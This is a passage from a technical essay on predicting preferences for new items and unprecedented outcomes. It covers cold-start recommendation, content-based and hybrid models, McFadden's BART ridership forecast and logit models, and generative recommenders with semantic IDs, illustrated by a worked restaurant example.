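Placing a real person takes more than two ratings, because there are dozens of factors and the ratings are noisy. On a deliberately difficult sample of the Netflix data, Salakhutdinov and Mnih found that for people with fewer than five ratings, plain matrix factorization did no better than predicting each film's average rating. They improved on this by assuming that people who have rated similar sets of films have similar tastes. Even when they discarded a new person's ratings and kept only the list of films that person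 had rated, the error was 1.051, compared with 1.073 for the film averages.

The same mathematics applies to people and items. In the Bayesian version, the formula for placing a film from its ratings has the same form as the one for placing a person, and Ana's 4 and Ben's 7 were enough to place dish D. But we get the reactions differently. *Representation Learning for cold-start recommendation* (2014) notes that a new person must supply enough ratings for an accurate placement. Dee can do this today by tasting or remembering dishes already on the menu, but we can't place dish D until someone eats it.

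Other reactions can sometimes substitute for ratings. Nguyen and Takasu (2017), in *A Probabilistic Model for the Cold-Start Problem in Rating Prediction*, used records of what people clicked on to learn about items nobody had rated. This helps online shops, where people look at far more products than they review, but it still relies on people's reactions to the item, in the form of clicks.

### Borrowing reactions to similar events

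For human values, the method is well suited to predicting how one more person will judge something that many others have already judged. Kim and Lee (2023) tested this in *AI-Augmented Surveys* using the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions and behaviour since 1972. Their data contain 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions, with the answers reduced to two options such as agree and disagree. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen "agree" above a randomly chosen "disagree", so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Matrix factorization scored 0.856 on individual missing answers. It still scored 0.807 when the survey had skipped a question for a whole year, leaving only answers from people surveyed in other years.

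An outcome that nobody has judged is like dish D. Predicting from other people's ratings gives every such outcome the same default score, however closely people agree about everything else. An unprecedented catastrophe and an unprecedented blessing would both score about the average of what people have experienced so far.

Even if few outcomes are entirely new and we have records of how people reacted to many similar ones, we still have to decide which past outcomes count as similar. If we treat dish D as similar to dish B, because both are spicy, and copy Cai's rating of B, we predict a 2. If we treat it as similar to dish C, because both are sweet and spicy, we predict a 5. We can't use the ratings to decide, because they show that two items are similar only when the same people rated them alike, and nobody has rated D. We have to compare the dishes themselves. The Usenet system also depended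 on a judgement from outside the ratings, since its separate tables matched the topics people had already sorted the articles into.

Past reactions become useful once we have some other way to compare the new option with old ones. If the menu shows that a new dish closely resembles dish C, we can infer from C's ratings that Cai will probably like it more than Ana will. The reply therefore works only as well as our measure of similarity, which has to be based on the features that people's reactions depend on.

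Kim and Lee's results show how much accuracy depends on that measure. They also tried to predict answers to questions they had removed entirely from the training data, using a language model to turn each question's wording into a list of numbers so that answers to related questions could inform the prediction. With the same survey answers, the score was 0.573, 0.661 or 0.701, depending on which of three language models they used. The best of these had scored 0.862 on questions skipped for a year. Its estimates of how many people would agree were within five percentage points of the truth for 17.5% of the removed questions, compared with 73.6% of the skipped ones.

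Those language models are old and small by current standards, so newer ones may find better comparisons. But Kim and Lee removed questions at random from a survey that tends to ask several questions about each subject, so the training data probably still included similar questions for many of the removed ones, and it would include fewer for a question about something unprecedented.

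## Predicting from attributes

Nobody has eaten dish D, but the menu lists it as (1, 2), meaning one unit of sweetness and two of spice. A content-based recommender uses visible attributes like these. For each person u, it learns a list w_u with one weight per attribute, and predicts that u will rate item i at w_u·a_i, where a_i lists the item's attributes. This is the same dot product as in matrix factorization, except that the item's numbers come from its description.

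The system finds a person's weights from that person's own past ratings, by making this total as small as possible:

Σ (r_ui − w_u·a_i)² + λ|w_u|²

Statisticians call this ridge regression. Without the penalty, Ana's ratings of 2, 1 and 3 for dishes A, B and C give weights of exactly (2, 1), and the other two diners' ratings also give exact weights.

| Person | Weights learned from A, B and C | Prediction for dish D (1, 2) | Prediction without the menu |
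|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 | 2.00 |
| Ben | (1, 3) | 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 | 2.67 |
| Cai | (3, 2) | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 3.33 |

All three predictions are right, while the personal averages in the last column are all too low. But the improvement depends on the earlier straight-line assumption, because dish D is spicier than anything on record.

### An attribute nobody has tasted

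Now the kitchen adds dish E, grapefruit with honey. It has a sweetness of 1, no spice and a bitterness of 1, and no earlier dish was bitter. Ana's predicted rating is 2 + b, where b is her weight for bitterness. Her past ratings fit equally well whether b is −3, 0 or 2, because the model multiplies b by zero for every dish she has rated. Statisticians call such a weight unidentified, and more ratings of dishes without bitterness would not help.

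The software still predicts a rating. As with unrated items in matrix factorization, the penalty sets the unknown b to zero, so the system predicts that Ana will give dish E a 2, the same rating she gave dish A. This treats bitterness as having no effect, when its effect is actually unknown. A Bayesian version instead keeps a distribution of plausible weights. If that distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the prediction for dish E is 2 give or take 2, and for a dish three times as bitter it is 2 give or take 6. We could also start from a negative mean, since many people dislike bitter food, but that information has to come from outside this restaurant's ratings.

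Something similar happens when two attributes always occur together. Suppose the kitchen had put the same bitter herb in every spicy dish. Cai's 2 for dish B would be the sum of a weight for spice and a weight for bitterness, which could be 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. The penalty favours an even split of 1 and 1. All these pairs of weights predict equally well while the kitchen keeps using the herb, but they give different predictions for the first spicy dish without it.

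### Learning from everyone what the attributes mean

A purely content-based system also wastes information, because it learns each person's weights only from that person's ratings. Suppose the menu lists ingredients instead of flavours, and one of them is a sweet chilli sauce that Cai has never eaten. Cai's weight for the sauce is unidentified, just like Ana's for bitterness. But Ana and Ben have both eaten a dish made with one portion of the sauce, which Ana rated 3 and Ben rated 4.

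A hybrid system can use those ratings. It already has everyone's tastes for sweetness and spice, such as (2, 1) for Ana and (1, 3) for Ben, and it solves for the sweetness s and spice p in a portion of sauce. Ana's rating gives 2s + p = 3 and Ben's gives s + 3p = 4, so s = 1 and p = 1. A portion of sauce is therefore worth 3 + 2 = 5 points to Cai, whose tastes are (3, 2). A new dish with one portion of sauce and one chilli (worth 2 points to Cai) should get a 7 from Cai, although Cai has never tried the sauce and nobody has tried the dish.

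Inductive matrix completion is the general form of this method. *Provable Inductive Matrix Completion* (2013) writes the rating that person i gives item j as

R_ij = x_iᵀ W y_j

where x_i lists the person's attributes, y_j lists the item's attributes, and W is a table of weights learned from everyone's ratings. Each entry of W is the number of points that one unit of some personal attribute adds to one unit of some item attribute. Engineers usually split W into two smaller tables, U and V, so that the rating becomes (Uᵀx_i)·(Vᵀy_j). As *Nonlinear Inductive Matrix Completion based on One-layer Neural Networks* (2018) explains, this is a dot product of latent factors again, except that the factors are now a linear function of the attributes. In the restaurant, V is the table that converts ingredients into sweetness and spice.

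The system learns U and V by minimising an objective that *Collaborative Self-Attention for Recommender Systems* (2019) gives in full:

Σ_observed f(x_iᵀU·y_jᵀV; r_ij) + ½λ_u|U|² + ½λ_v|V|²

f is the error of a single prediction, such as the squared error. If each person's only attribute is their identity (a 1 in their own position and 0 everywhere else), U is a list of everyone's tastes. If each item's only attribute is also its identity, the formula becomes ordinary matrix factorization, which cannot handle a new item because that item shares no attributes with the others.

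Real attributes help because they reduce the number of unknowns. The earlier table of 1,000 people, 1,000 items and ten tastes had 19,900 unknown numbers. With 50 attributes for people and 50 for items, W has only 900, and a new item adds none. But the penalty gives an ingredient that nobody has eaten a row of zeros in V, so pooling the ratings solves Cai's problem with the sauce but doesn't help with dish E. The basic method also assumes that an ingredient contributes the same amount whatever else is in the dish. The 2018 paper relaxes this assumption a little by passing the combined attributes through a nonlinear function.

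### An early test on films

Schein and colleagues ran one of the first careful tests of a hybrid on items with no ratings. They used MovieLens ratings from 943 people and removed 331 of the 1,682 films from the training data. The only attributes were cast lists, limited to actors billed in the top ten who had appeared in more than one film.

Their model assumes that people belong, in varying proportions, to hidden groups z with different preferences for actors. The probability of seeing person p together with actor a is

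P(p, a) = Σ_z P(p) P(z|p) P(a|z)

The model was trained on data in which each record of a person rating a film had been replaced with one record for each actor in the film. The trained model therefore contains no films. To be recommended, a new film was "folded in", which means finding the mixture of groups that best accounts for its cast while holding everything else fixed.

Suppose there are two groups and a new film has three actors. Two of the actors are four times as probable under the first group as under the second, and the third is four times as probable under the second as under the first. We start by assigning the film half to each group. Each of the first two actors then points to the first group with probability 0.8, and the third with probability 0.2. The average, 0.6, becomes the film's new share in the first group. Repeating the calculation with 0.6 gives 0.66, and the share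 eventually settles at 0.78. The system then recommends the film to people who belong mostly to the first group.

Schein and colleagues compared the hybrid with a naive Bayes classifier, a purely content-based method that learns from each person's ratings separately. They scored both methods on a global measure and a per-customer measure. The global measure ranks all person-film pairs together, so a system can recommend many films to some people and none to others. The per-customer measure requires the same number of recommendations for everyone. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures. They also tried trivial rules, such as recommending every film to the most active users first.

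| Task | Measure | Hybrid | Pure content | Trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict who will rate a new film | Per customer | 0.637 | 0.584 | 0.5 |
| Predict who will rate a new film | Global | 0.743 | 0.604 | 0.747 (most active people first) |
| Predict who will give it 4 or 5 stars | Per customer | 0.551 | 0.598 | 0.5 |
| Predict who will give it 4 or 5 stars | Global | 0.478 | 0.632 | 0.662 (highest average raters first) |

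On the global measure, the hybrid is much better than chance at predicting who will rate a film, but a rule that ignores the film does as well. Nearly all of the hybrid's score could therefore come from knowing which people rate a lot of films. The per-customer measure removes this advantage, and the hybrid's score of 0.637 there is the best evidence that cast lists help match new films to people. That score is modest, since a perfect system would have scored 0.981.

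In the last two rows, the test included only films that people had rated, and the task was to guess which ones they liked. On the global measure, a person's own average rating beat both methods, and the hybrid did slightly worse than chance. The hybrid did poorly partly because Schein and colleagues had trained it only on which films people rated, not on how many stars they gave. A model can be fairly good at predicting what people will choose but useless at predicting what they will like.

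### How closely to copy the old ratings

Cast lists give little information about a film. Newer systems use much richer descriptions, including lists of numbers that other models compute from text, images or sound. These descriptions carry over to new items, but they still don't directly contain the patterns of behaviour that collaborative filtering finds. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) calls this the gap between the semantic and the collaborative.

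One way to predict preferences for an unrated item is to train a model to estimate, from the item's description, the latent factors that matrix factorization would have given it. Meehan and Pauwels (2026) argue in *Sparse Contrastive Learning for Content-Based Cold Item Recommendation* that factors learned from behaviour partly reflect how popular each item was, so the model ends up estimating a new item's popularity from its description alone, and its predictions become erratic.

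Their own method leaves those factors out. A neural network converts each item's description into a list of numbers, and a person's list is the sum of the lists for everything they have chosen. The score for a new item is the dot product of its list and the person's. Training adjusts the network so that items people chose score high and others score low. On items held out of training, they measured Recall@20, the share of the items a person chose that appear in the system's top 20. On clothing, their best version scored 0.149 and the best existing method scored 0.139. On electronics, the scores were 0.053 and 0.038.

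Although the paper describes its method as purely content-based, the method learns from everyone's choices which similarities between descriptions matter. It is therefore closer to the chilli sauce example than to a system that learns from Cai alone. The result is evidence against copying latent factors, but not against using other people's reactions.

Other work favors hybrids. *Maximum Impact with Fewer Features* (2025) assumes that hybrids typically beat purely content-based methods. *Let It Go?* (2025) starts each item's factors at values computed from its content, then lets training add a small correction. On new items, this beat a content-based method on all three datasets tested, but that method was a simple one that recommended the items closest to the average description of a person's past items. When the correction was allowed to grow large, accuracy on new items fell, which fits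 Meehan and Pauwels' argument. Corrections learned from reactions to old items don't help with an item that has had no reactions, and they can pull the rest of the system away from the descriptions it relies on to make predictions for new items.

Rogers, Li and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence, in *Keeping the Index Open*, that it helps to learn which attributes matter. They removed some MovieLens films entirely from training and then recommended those films from their features. Their model reached a Recall@20 of 0.172, compared with 0.124 for the best of three methods designed for cold start, and scored about three times as high as an untrained rule that compared descriptions. On familiar films, its Recall@20 was 5.2% lower than that of the strongest model that learns separate numbers for each film.

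All these scores are low in absolute terms. Even the best electronics system's top 20 lists included only about one in twenty of the new products that people went on to choose. That is far better than picking at random from thousands of products, but far from reliably predicting what somebody wants. These tests are also easier than predicting preferences about unprecedented outcomes, because researchers usually hold items out at random, as Kim and Lee did with survey questions, and most of those items probably closely resemble others in the training data.

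### Forecasting a railway before it opened

Economists have tested the same idea on an option less like those in the training data. In the early 1970s, planners wanted to know how many people would use BART, an electric rapid transit railway being built in the San Francisco Bay Area. The usual tool was the gravity model, which assumes the number of trips between two zones is proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. This model treats trips as flows and is little help in predicting how travellers would respond to a new kind of transport.

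Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley who later received the Nobel prize partly for this work, proposed modelling each traveller's choice instead. McFadden recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002) that he was looking for an "acid test" of whether the method could forecast demand for an entirely new way of travelling, and BART provided one.

In this approach, the value of option i to a traveller is

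U_i = β·x_i + ε_i

The list x_i holds the option's attributes, such as its cost and the minutes spent walking, waiting and riding. β holds the weights, and ε_i stands for everything the researcher hasn't measured. The traveller picks the option with the highest value. If the unmeasured parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing option i is

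P(i) = exp(β·x_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j)

where the sum runs over all the available options. This is the logit model. β·x_i is the content-based recommender's dot product, but the logit model converts it into a probability of choice instead of a rating. Another difference is that travellers share the same weights, with some adjustments for personal circumstances such as income and the number of cars in the household.

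The model can forecast BART ridership before anyone has ridden it. Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices between cars and buses, work out BART's times and costs from the plans, and add a term for BART to the sum. Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977) gives the weights estimated from 771 workers before the railway opened. A minute on a bus or train counted for −0.0259 and a minute of walking for −0.0689, so people disliked walking about 2.7 times as much as riding. If a train saved 20 minutes of riding on a round trip, added 10 minutes of walking, and otherwise matched the bus, the difference in value would be 20 × 0.0259 − 10 × 0.0689 = −0.171. Since exp(−0.171) is 0.84, the train should attract 84 passengers for every 100 on the bus.

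McFadden's team interviewed travellers again in 1975, when BART was running. This is how the forecast compared with the ways people actually travelled to work:

| Way of travelling to work | Forecast share | Actual share | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

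The official forecast predicted that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden says it was loosely based on gravity-model calculations, with some boosterism added. Melvin Webber's introduction to McFadden's article in ACCESS Magazine reports that BART expected 258,500 passengers in 1975 and got 131,400.

Nobody in the region had ridden BART, yet weights learned from cars and buses appear to have predicted its share almost exactly. At first glance, this answers the objection that statistical methods must fail when an outcome has no precedent.

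### How much of the match was luck

McFadden is more modest about the result, and says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, so they underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. They also expected more people to keep using buses than did. These errors happened to cancel out in the total for BART.

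Train's paper, written soon after the event, shows a larger problem. It reports predictions for each way of reaching the railway:

| Way of reaching BART | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| By bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| By car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |

The full forecast was almost double the true figure. Train then removed the option of walking to BART, along with the four people in the sample who had chosen it, and recalculated the shares. The new forecast for BART was 6.3% and the actual share was 6.2%. These and all the other recalculated shares match McFadden's table to the decimal place, so the famous figures appear to come from this second calculation. McFadden's article doesn't mention the removal.

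Removing the option was a reasonable way to test the rest of the model, but it was removed because the forecast had failed, which nobody could have known before the railway opened. A fair test of prediction therefore compares the original forecast of 12.3% with the actual share of 6.8%. That forecast was still closer than the official 15%, but by much less than the forecast with the option removed.

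Even the agreement within a tenth of a point is partly due to chance. Four people made up 0.63% of the sample, so it contained about 635 people, of whom roughly 39 were BART riders in the second calculation. Random variation in who was interviewed would typically move the share by about one percentage point in either direction, so even a perfect model would usually have missed by more than a tenth of a point.

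Train considered whether the large error arose because people value the same attribute differently on BART than on a bus. For example, waiting indoors for BART may be more pleasant than waiting at a bus stop, and walking through a station car park may be worse than walking along a pavement. Train tested four such attributes and found no significant difference between bus and BART for any of them. The sample had so few BART riders that the tests could have detected only a large difference, but the result is some evidence that weights for familiar attributes carried over to the new railway.

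The other possibility was that walking to BART had some attribute that no earlier way of travelling had. Train tested this by refitting the model with data from after the opening. Compared with walking to a bus, walking to BART was significantly less attractive than its times and costs implied. The forecast had assumed that the unmeasured attributes of the two were worth the same, so it in effect gave no weight to whatever put people off walking to BART. As with dish E, the older data contained no information about that attribute. Train's test shows that the missing attribute mattered but doesn't identify it.

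Part of the remaining error came from describing the bus service incorrectly. To calculate walking times for 1975, the researchers started from a computer model of the transit network planned for 1980. They deleted the extra bus lines but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. The buses therefore looked more convenient than they were, which would explain why the predicted number of bus passengers was too high.

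The test also concerned population shares, which are easier to predict than one person's choice because individual errors partly cancel. The model correctly predicted 67.8% of the workers' choices in the sample used to estimate the weights, while guessing that everyone drove alone would have been right for 55.6%.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Another possible cause was the logit formula itself. The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β·x_i − β·x_j), which depends only on those two options. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It makes forecasting a new option simple, because the new option takes the same proportion of customers from every existing one, but the forecasts can be absurd.

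In the standard example, commuters are split evenly between driving and taking a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Half the commuters should still drive, and the other half should split between the two buses. But the logit formula keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers at one to one and gives the blue bus the same share as the red. It therefore predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, so the share who drive falls from a half to a third.

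A model with this flaw will tend to overestimate demand for a new option that closely resembles an old one. BART resembled the buses, so the flaw might explain why the model predicted too many passengers. To test this, Train fitted two other models in which people first choose between driving, carpooling and public transport, and then choose a kind of public transport. The logit model had overestimated total use of public transport by 37%. The other two overestimated it by 35% and 22%, so the logit formula was at most part of the problem.

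The more general remedy is the mixed logit, which allows people's weights to differ. Instead of one β for everybody, it uses a distribution of weights and averages the logit probabilities over it:

P(i) = ∫ [exp(α·x_i) / Σ_j exp(α·x_j)] dG(α)

where G describes how the weights α vary across the population. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car by nine to one and the other half prefer the bus by nine to one. Overall, car and red bus again get 50% each. When the blue bus arrives, the car's share falls from 90% to 82% in the first group and from 10% to 5% in the second, so its overall share is about 44% instead of 33%. The independence property still holds within each group, but no longer for the population. If the two groups had even stronger preferences, the car's share would stay closer to 50%.

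McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions a mixed logit can come as close as we like to the choice probabilities of any population whose members each pick the option they value most. They acknowledge that the theorem gives no practical guidance on which distribution to choose or how many terms to include.

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which such models are flexible enough for a fixed set of options. Roughly, the number of attributes must be at least the number of options minus one. In the restaurant example, with only sweetness and spice as attributes, the value of the sweet dish plus the value of the spicy dish always equals the value of the dish that is both plus the value of plain rice. A diner who likes sugar and chilli separately but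 hates them together would rank the sweet dish and the spicy dish above the other two. No additive weights can produce that ranking, so a mixture of people with additive weights can't produce it either, except through random noise.

In the 2026 version of the paper, the same thing happens with real data on DVD sales. With four products and two attributes, the usual mixed logit cannot closely approximate half of all possible rankings. In the paper's example, a shop has to drop one product and uses the model to predict what its customers will do. The model can predict that they will switch to other products when a quarter of the market would buy nothing.

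We can fix the restaurant model by adding a third attribute, sweetness times spice, which gives it three attributes for four dishes. The new attribute's weight can be estimated only if someone has tried a dish that is both sweet and spicy. Otherwise the attribute is zero in every past observation, and its weight is as unidentified as the weight for bitterness. A more flexible model can represent more patterns, but the added flexibility doesn't provide the evidence needed to choose between them for a new option.

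Researchers can get such evidence by asking people about the option before it exists. *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns* estimates mixed logits from a survey of customers' stated preferences among petrol, electric, methanol and natural gas vehicles.

### The usual record of transit forecasts

Few forecasts of new railways have been as accurate as the one McFadden reports. *Scaling the Summit*, in Transfers Magazine, reports that in 1989 Don Pickrell compared forecast and actual passenger numbers for all ten federally funded urban rail projects then running in the United States. Every forecast was too high, by an average of 65%. Forecasts for 15 projects completed between 2008 and 2011 were still too high by an average of 48%, although four of the projects attracted more passengers than expected. Train's full forecast for BART was about 80% too high,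 which is an ordinary error by this standard.

Much of this record reflects how people used the models. A ridership forecast passes through several stages, each with assumptions about population, the economy and travel times, and small mistakes grow from one stage to the next. Forecasters also had clients who wanted their projects built. If a forecast came out low, they searched for errors, but they could accept a surprisingly high one as good news. Correcting only the errors that lower a forecast leaves an upward bias even when nobody intends to deceive.

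Ridership forecasts became more accurate partly by accident. In 2003 the Federal Transit Administration introduced software called Summit to calculate how much time travellers would save. Summit also produced detailed reports on the forecasts, which exposed mistakes that had gone unnoticed for years. Forecasts for projects that opened after 2007, the first to benefit from the software, were significantly better. The agency later stopped using the measure of time savings, but the better checking continued.

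These failures therefore show that a forecast can go badly wrong before anyone's preferences enter into it, because the description of the new option is wrong or because somebody wants a particular answer. They don't show that attributes are a poor basis for prediction. An AI system judging an unprecedented outcome would also depend on a description of that outcome, which it would usually have to predict as well.

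A later test isolates the preferences better. *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* estimated how passengers in Amsterdam chose their routes before a new metro line opened, then checked the predictions after it opened. Most of the weights had changed between the two periods, but the old model still predicted nearly as well as one fitted to the new data. This suggests that weights can be somewhat wrong and still give useful forecasts.

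The same study found that predictions became much worse when the model used one set of weights for all kinds of transport instead of separate weights for each. Amsterdam already had metro lines, so the researchers could learn how passengers valued a minute on the metro. The forecasters in San Francisco had no such data for BART and had to borrow the weights from buses and cars, as forecasters must for any wholly new kind of option.

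## Text descriptions and learned item codes

In the examples so far, someone chose and recorded the attributes, such as minutes of walking or units of spice. Most new products come with a title and a written description instead. Recent recommenders process this text with language models, which have learned from huge amounts of writing which words and phrases have similar meanings.

Many of these systems also predict in a different way. In generative recommendation, the model takes the items a person has already chosen and generates the name of the next one, token by token, just as a language model generates the next words of a text. If an item's name has three tokens, y₁, y₂ and y₃, its probability given the person's history H is

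P(item | H) = P(y₁ | H) × P(y₂ | H, y₁) × P(y₃ | H, y₁, y₂)

Training raises this probability for the items people actually chose next. To make recommendations, the system usually uses beam search, which keeps and extends only the most probable beginnings at each step. One improbable token is enough to eliminate an item, even if the others are fairly probable. If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001, the item's probability is 0.0002.

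### Three ways to name an item

Suppose the kitchen adds sweet chilli noodles to the menu. The system could name the dish with an arbitrary number, such as 4817. That number would identify the dish uniquely but not describe it, and the model has not been trained to generate it. If the system used the title instead, the model could connect the noodles with dishes people have eaten, because its training already covered the words "sweet" and "chilli".

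The third option is a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes computed from the item's description so that similar items share codes. According to the tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta have used semantic IDs in the systems that rank their recommendations.

### How TIGER computes a semantic ID

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIGER, the system that most later work uses for comparison. TIGER first combines a product's title, price, brand and category into a sentence. A pretrained text model, Sentence-T5, converts the sentence into 768 numbers, and a small neural network compresses these to 32.

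The next step, quantization, turns the 32 numbers into codes. TIGER has a codebook of 256 entries, each also a list of 32 numbers. It finds the entry nearest to the item's numbers, and that entry's position in the codebook becomes the first code. It then subtracts the entry from the item's numbers, finds the nearest match for the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats the process with a third. The result is a sequence such as (7, 1, 4).

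The restaurant needs only two numbers per dish and two small codebooks:

| Position | First codebook | Second codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (−0.3, 0.1) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | |

Suppose the noodles have a sweetness of 1.2 and a spice of 1.7. The nearest entry in the first codebook is (1, 2), so the first code is 2 and the remainder is (0.2, −0.3). The entry in the second codebook nearest to this remainder is (0.2, −0.2), so the second code is 1. The noodles' semantic ID is (2, 1), which stands for a dish with a sweetness of 1.2 and a spice of 1.8.

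Dish D, at exactly (1, 2), also gets the codes (2, 1). TIGER handles such ties by adding an arbitrary final code, so the two dishes become (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1).

Three codebooks of 256 entries each give about 16.8 million possible combinations from 768 tokens. The first code tends to correspond to a broad category. When Rajput and colleagues trained a version with only four possible first codes on beauty products, one of the four covered most of the hair products. Meaningful codes also helped with familiar items. On the beauty data, TIGER's recall within the top ten (Recall@10) was 0.0648, compared with 0.0434 with random codes.

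To test TIGER on new items, the researchers removed 5% of the test items from the beauty training data. Whenever TIGER generated a semantic ID, the system also considered new items that shared the ID's first three codes, up to a fixed share of the recommendation list. With that share set at 10%, TIGER did better than looking for products with similar descriptions.

Yang, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Generative and Dense Retrieval for Sequential Recommendation*, object that this quota requires knowing in advance how many recommendations should be new. Their own implementation of TIGER scored close to zero on new items in most datasets. Its probabilities always ranked the correct new item too low for beam search to keep, because the model had overfitted to its training items. Also giving the model the text embedding (the list of numbers computed from the description) didn't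 help. But a model that predicted an embedding and compared it with every item's embedding did find some of the new items. The descriptions therefore contained useful information, much of which was lost when the model had to generate an exact name.

### Items that arrived later

*Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* compares ten models on toys from Amazon, short videos from MicroLens, and games from the online shop Steam. For each dataset, the researchers sorted the interactions by date and trained the models on the first 90%. An item counted as new if it first appeared in the remaining 10%. This is closer to real use than removing items at random, because the models learn only from interactions that happened before the new items appeared.

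Each cell below gives Recall@10 on warm items, then on new ones.

| Model | How it names items | Toys | MicroLens | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Number | 0.0675 / 0.0012 | 0.0841 / 0.0007 | 0.0769 / 0.0015 |
| GRU4Rec | Number | 0.0174 / 0.0003 | 0.0714 / 0.0000 | 0.0675 / 0.0007 |
| RID | Number | 0.0522 / 0.0000 | 0.0511 / 0.0000 | 0.0413 / 0.0000 |
| P5 | Number | 0.0431 / 0.0000 | 0.0490 / 0.0000 | 0.0315 / 0.0000 |
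| TID | Title | 0.0416 / 0.0312 | 0.0467 / 0.0121 | 0.0476 / 0.0214 |
| GenRec | Title | 0.0251 / 0.0179 | 0.0349 / 0.0102 | 0.0295 / 0.0196 |
| TIGER | Semantic ID | 0.0712 / 0.0031 | 0.0816 / 0.0043 | 0.0803 / 0.0038 |
| LC-Rec | Semantic ID | 0.0756 / 0.0055 | 0.0823 / 0.0076 | 0.0815 / 0.0079 |
| OneRec | Semantic ID | 0.0802 / 0.0043 | 0.0844 / 0.0078 | 0.0834 / 0.0069 |
| DiffGRM | Semantic ID | 0.0827 / 0.0022 | 0.0836 / 0.0032 | 0.0801 / 0.0027 |

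Picking ten toys at random from the whole catalogue would give a recall of about 0.0008, so SASRec's 0.0012 on new toys is hardly better than guessing. TIGER, which uses semantic IDs, beats guessing but still loses about 96% of its accuracy when the toys are new, compared with only about 26% when the person is new. These "new" people, however, already had between one and ten past choices. TID, the better of the two title-based models, keeps three quarters of its accuracy on new toys, and its score there is ten times TIGER's.

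That factor of ten is the most favourable result for titles, and it comes from the smallest sample. Only 133 of the toys were new, compared with 1,008 of the videos and 2,417 of the games. On new items, TID scored nearly six times as high as the best semantic-ID model for toys, but less than three times as high for games and about one and a half times as high for videos. A video's title may describe it less fully than a toy's does.

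The researchers also dropped every item with fewer than five interactions, so a new item had to attract at least five in the last tenth of the record to be included. The test therefore leaves out new items that drew almost no interest in that period.

### Larger models, reinforcement learning and independent codes

To test whether a larger language model would improve accuracy on new items, the study built TIGER on four sizes of Flan-T5, a family of language models from Google, and kept everything else the same. Accuracy on new items rose slightly with each increase in size but stayed far below accuracy on warm items. All four models are small by current standards, so the result doesn't rule out a larger gain from today's models.

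Reinforcement learning, which here means further training that rewards the model for good recommendations, didn't help either. On new toys, OneRec's recall fell from 0.0045 to 0.0043 and TIGER's from 0.0031 to 0.0029. The study suggests that rewards based on old items push the model towards patterns common among them. That is plausible, but these drops are too small to show it. The last tenth of the toy data contains roughly 15,000 interactions, so a difference of 0.0002 amounts to a few correct recommendations at most.

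How the codes were computed mattered more. In TIGER's method, the second code describes what the first left out, so its meaning depends on the first. Optimized product quantization (OPQ) instead divides the item's numbers into groups and gives each group its own code. In the restaurant, one code might describe sweetness and another spice. The first dish to be both sweet and spicy would then have a new combination of familiar codes, each with the same meaning as before.

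When the researchers put different kinds of names into the same model, OPQ codes did noticeably better on new items than the other semantic IDs and were about as accurate on warm ones. Titles did best on new items. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that TIGER rarely reached new items even when all of those items' codes had appeared in training. Dependence between codes may also explain this result.

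However, independent codes alone don't ensure good performance on new items. DiffGRM also uses OPQ, yet it scored lowest on new items among the four semantic-ID models in all three datasets. The study describes DiffGRM as competitive on new items, but the reported results don't support that.

### Why names that transfer separate familiar items less well

The title-based models did well on new items and poorly on warm ones. On warm toys, TID's recall was about half of OneRec's. Both results arise because what a model learns about one title also applies to similar titles. Suppose the menu has two dishes called "chicken curry", and a hundred diners have loved one and left the other unfinished. A system that identifies dishes by number can easily learn the difference, but a system that uses only titles has to make the same prediction for both. This sharing hurts predictions when the dishes have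 their own records, but it is the only source of information about a third curry that nobody has tried.

Semantic IDs are a compromise between titles and arbitrary item numbers. Their shared codes carry some information over to new items, while the complete sequence still identifies one item. The models seem to rely heavily on the complete sequence, so they perform on new items more like models given arbitrary numbers than like models given titles.

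Shirkavand, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Catalog-Native LLM*, found the same weakness of titles on a much larger scale. On data from an online platform with hundreds of millions of users, a language model that saw only titles did far worse than SASRec. Their best model used both numbers and text, processed in separate parts of the network, and placed the right item in the top ten 16.6% more often than SASRec. The trade-off therefore applies to systems that use only one kind of name, and using both can avoid some of it. But a new item's number has no user data associated with it, so only the text helps.

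How much the trade-off matters depends on how often people choose new items. On toys, OneRec scores 0.0386 higher than TID on warm items and 0.0269 lower on new ones. If those figures stayed fixed, TID would be more accurate overall only when new items made up more than about 59% of choices. Few shops sell that many new items, so most have good reason to prefer names that work well for familiar products. A system that judges unprecedented outcomes deals only with new items, so choosing its method by the usual measure of a good recommender would lead to the wrong choice.

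### Better results on easier kinds of newness

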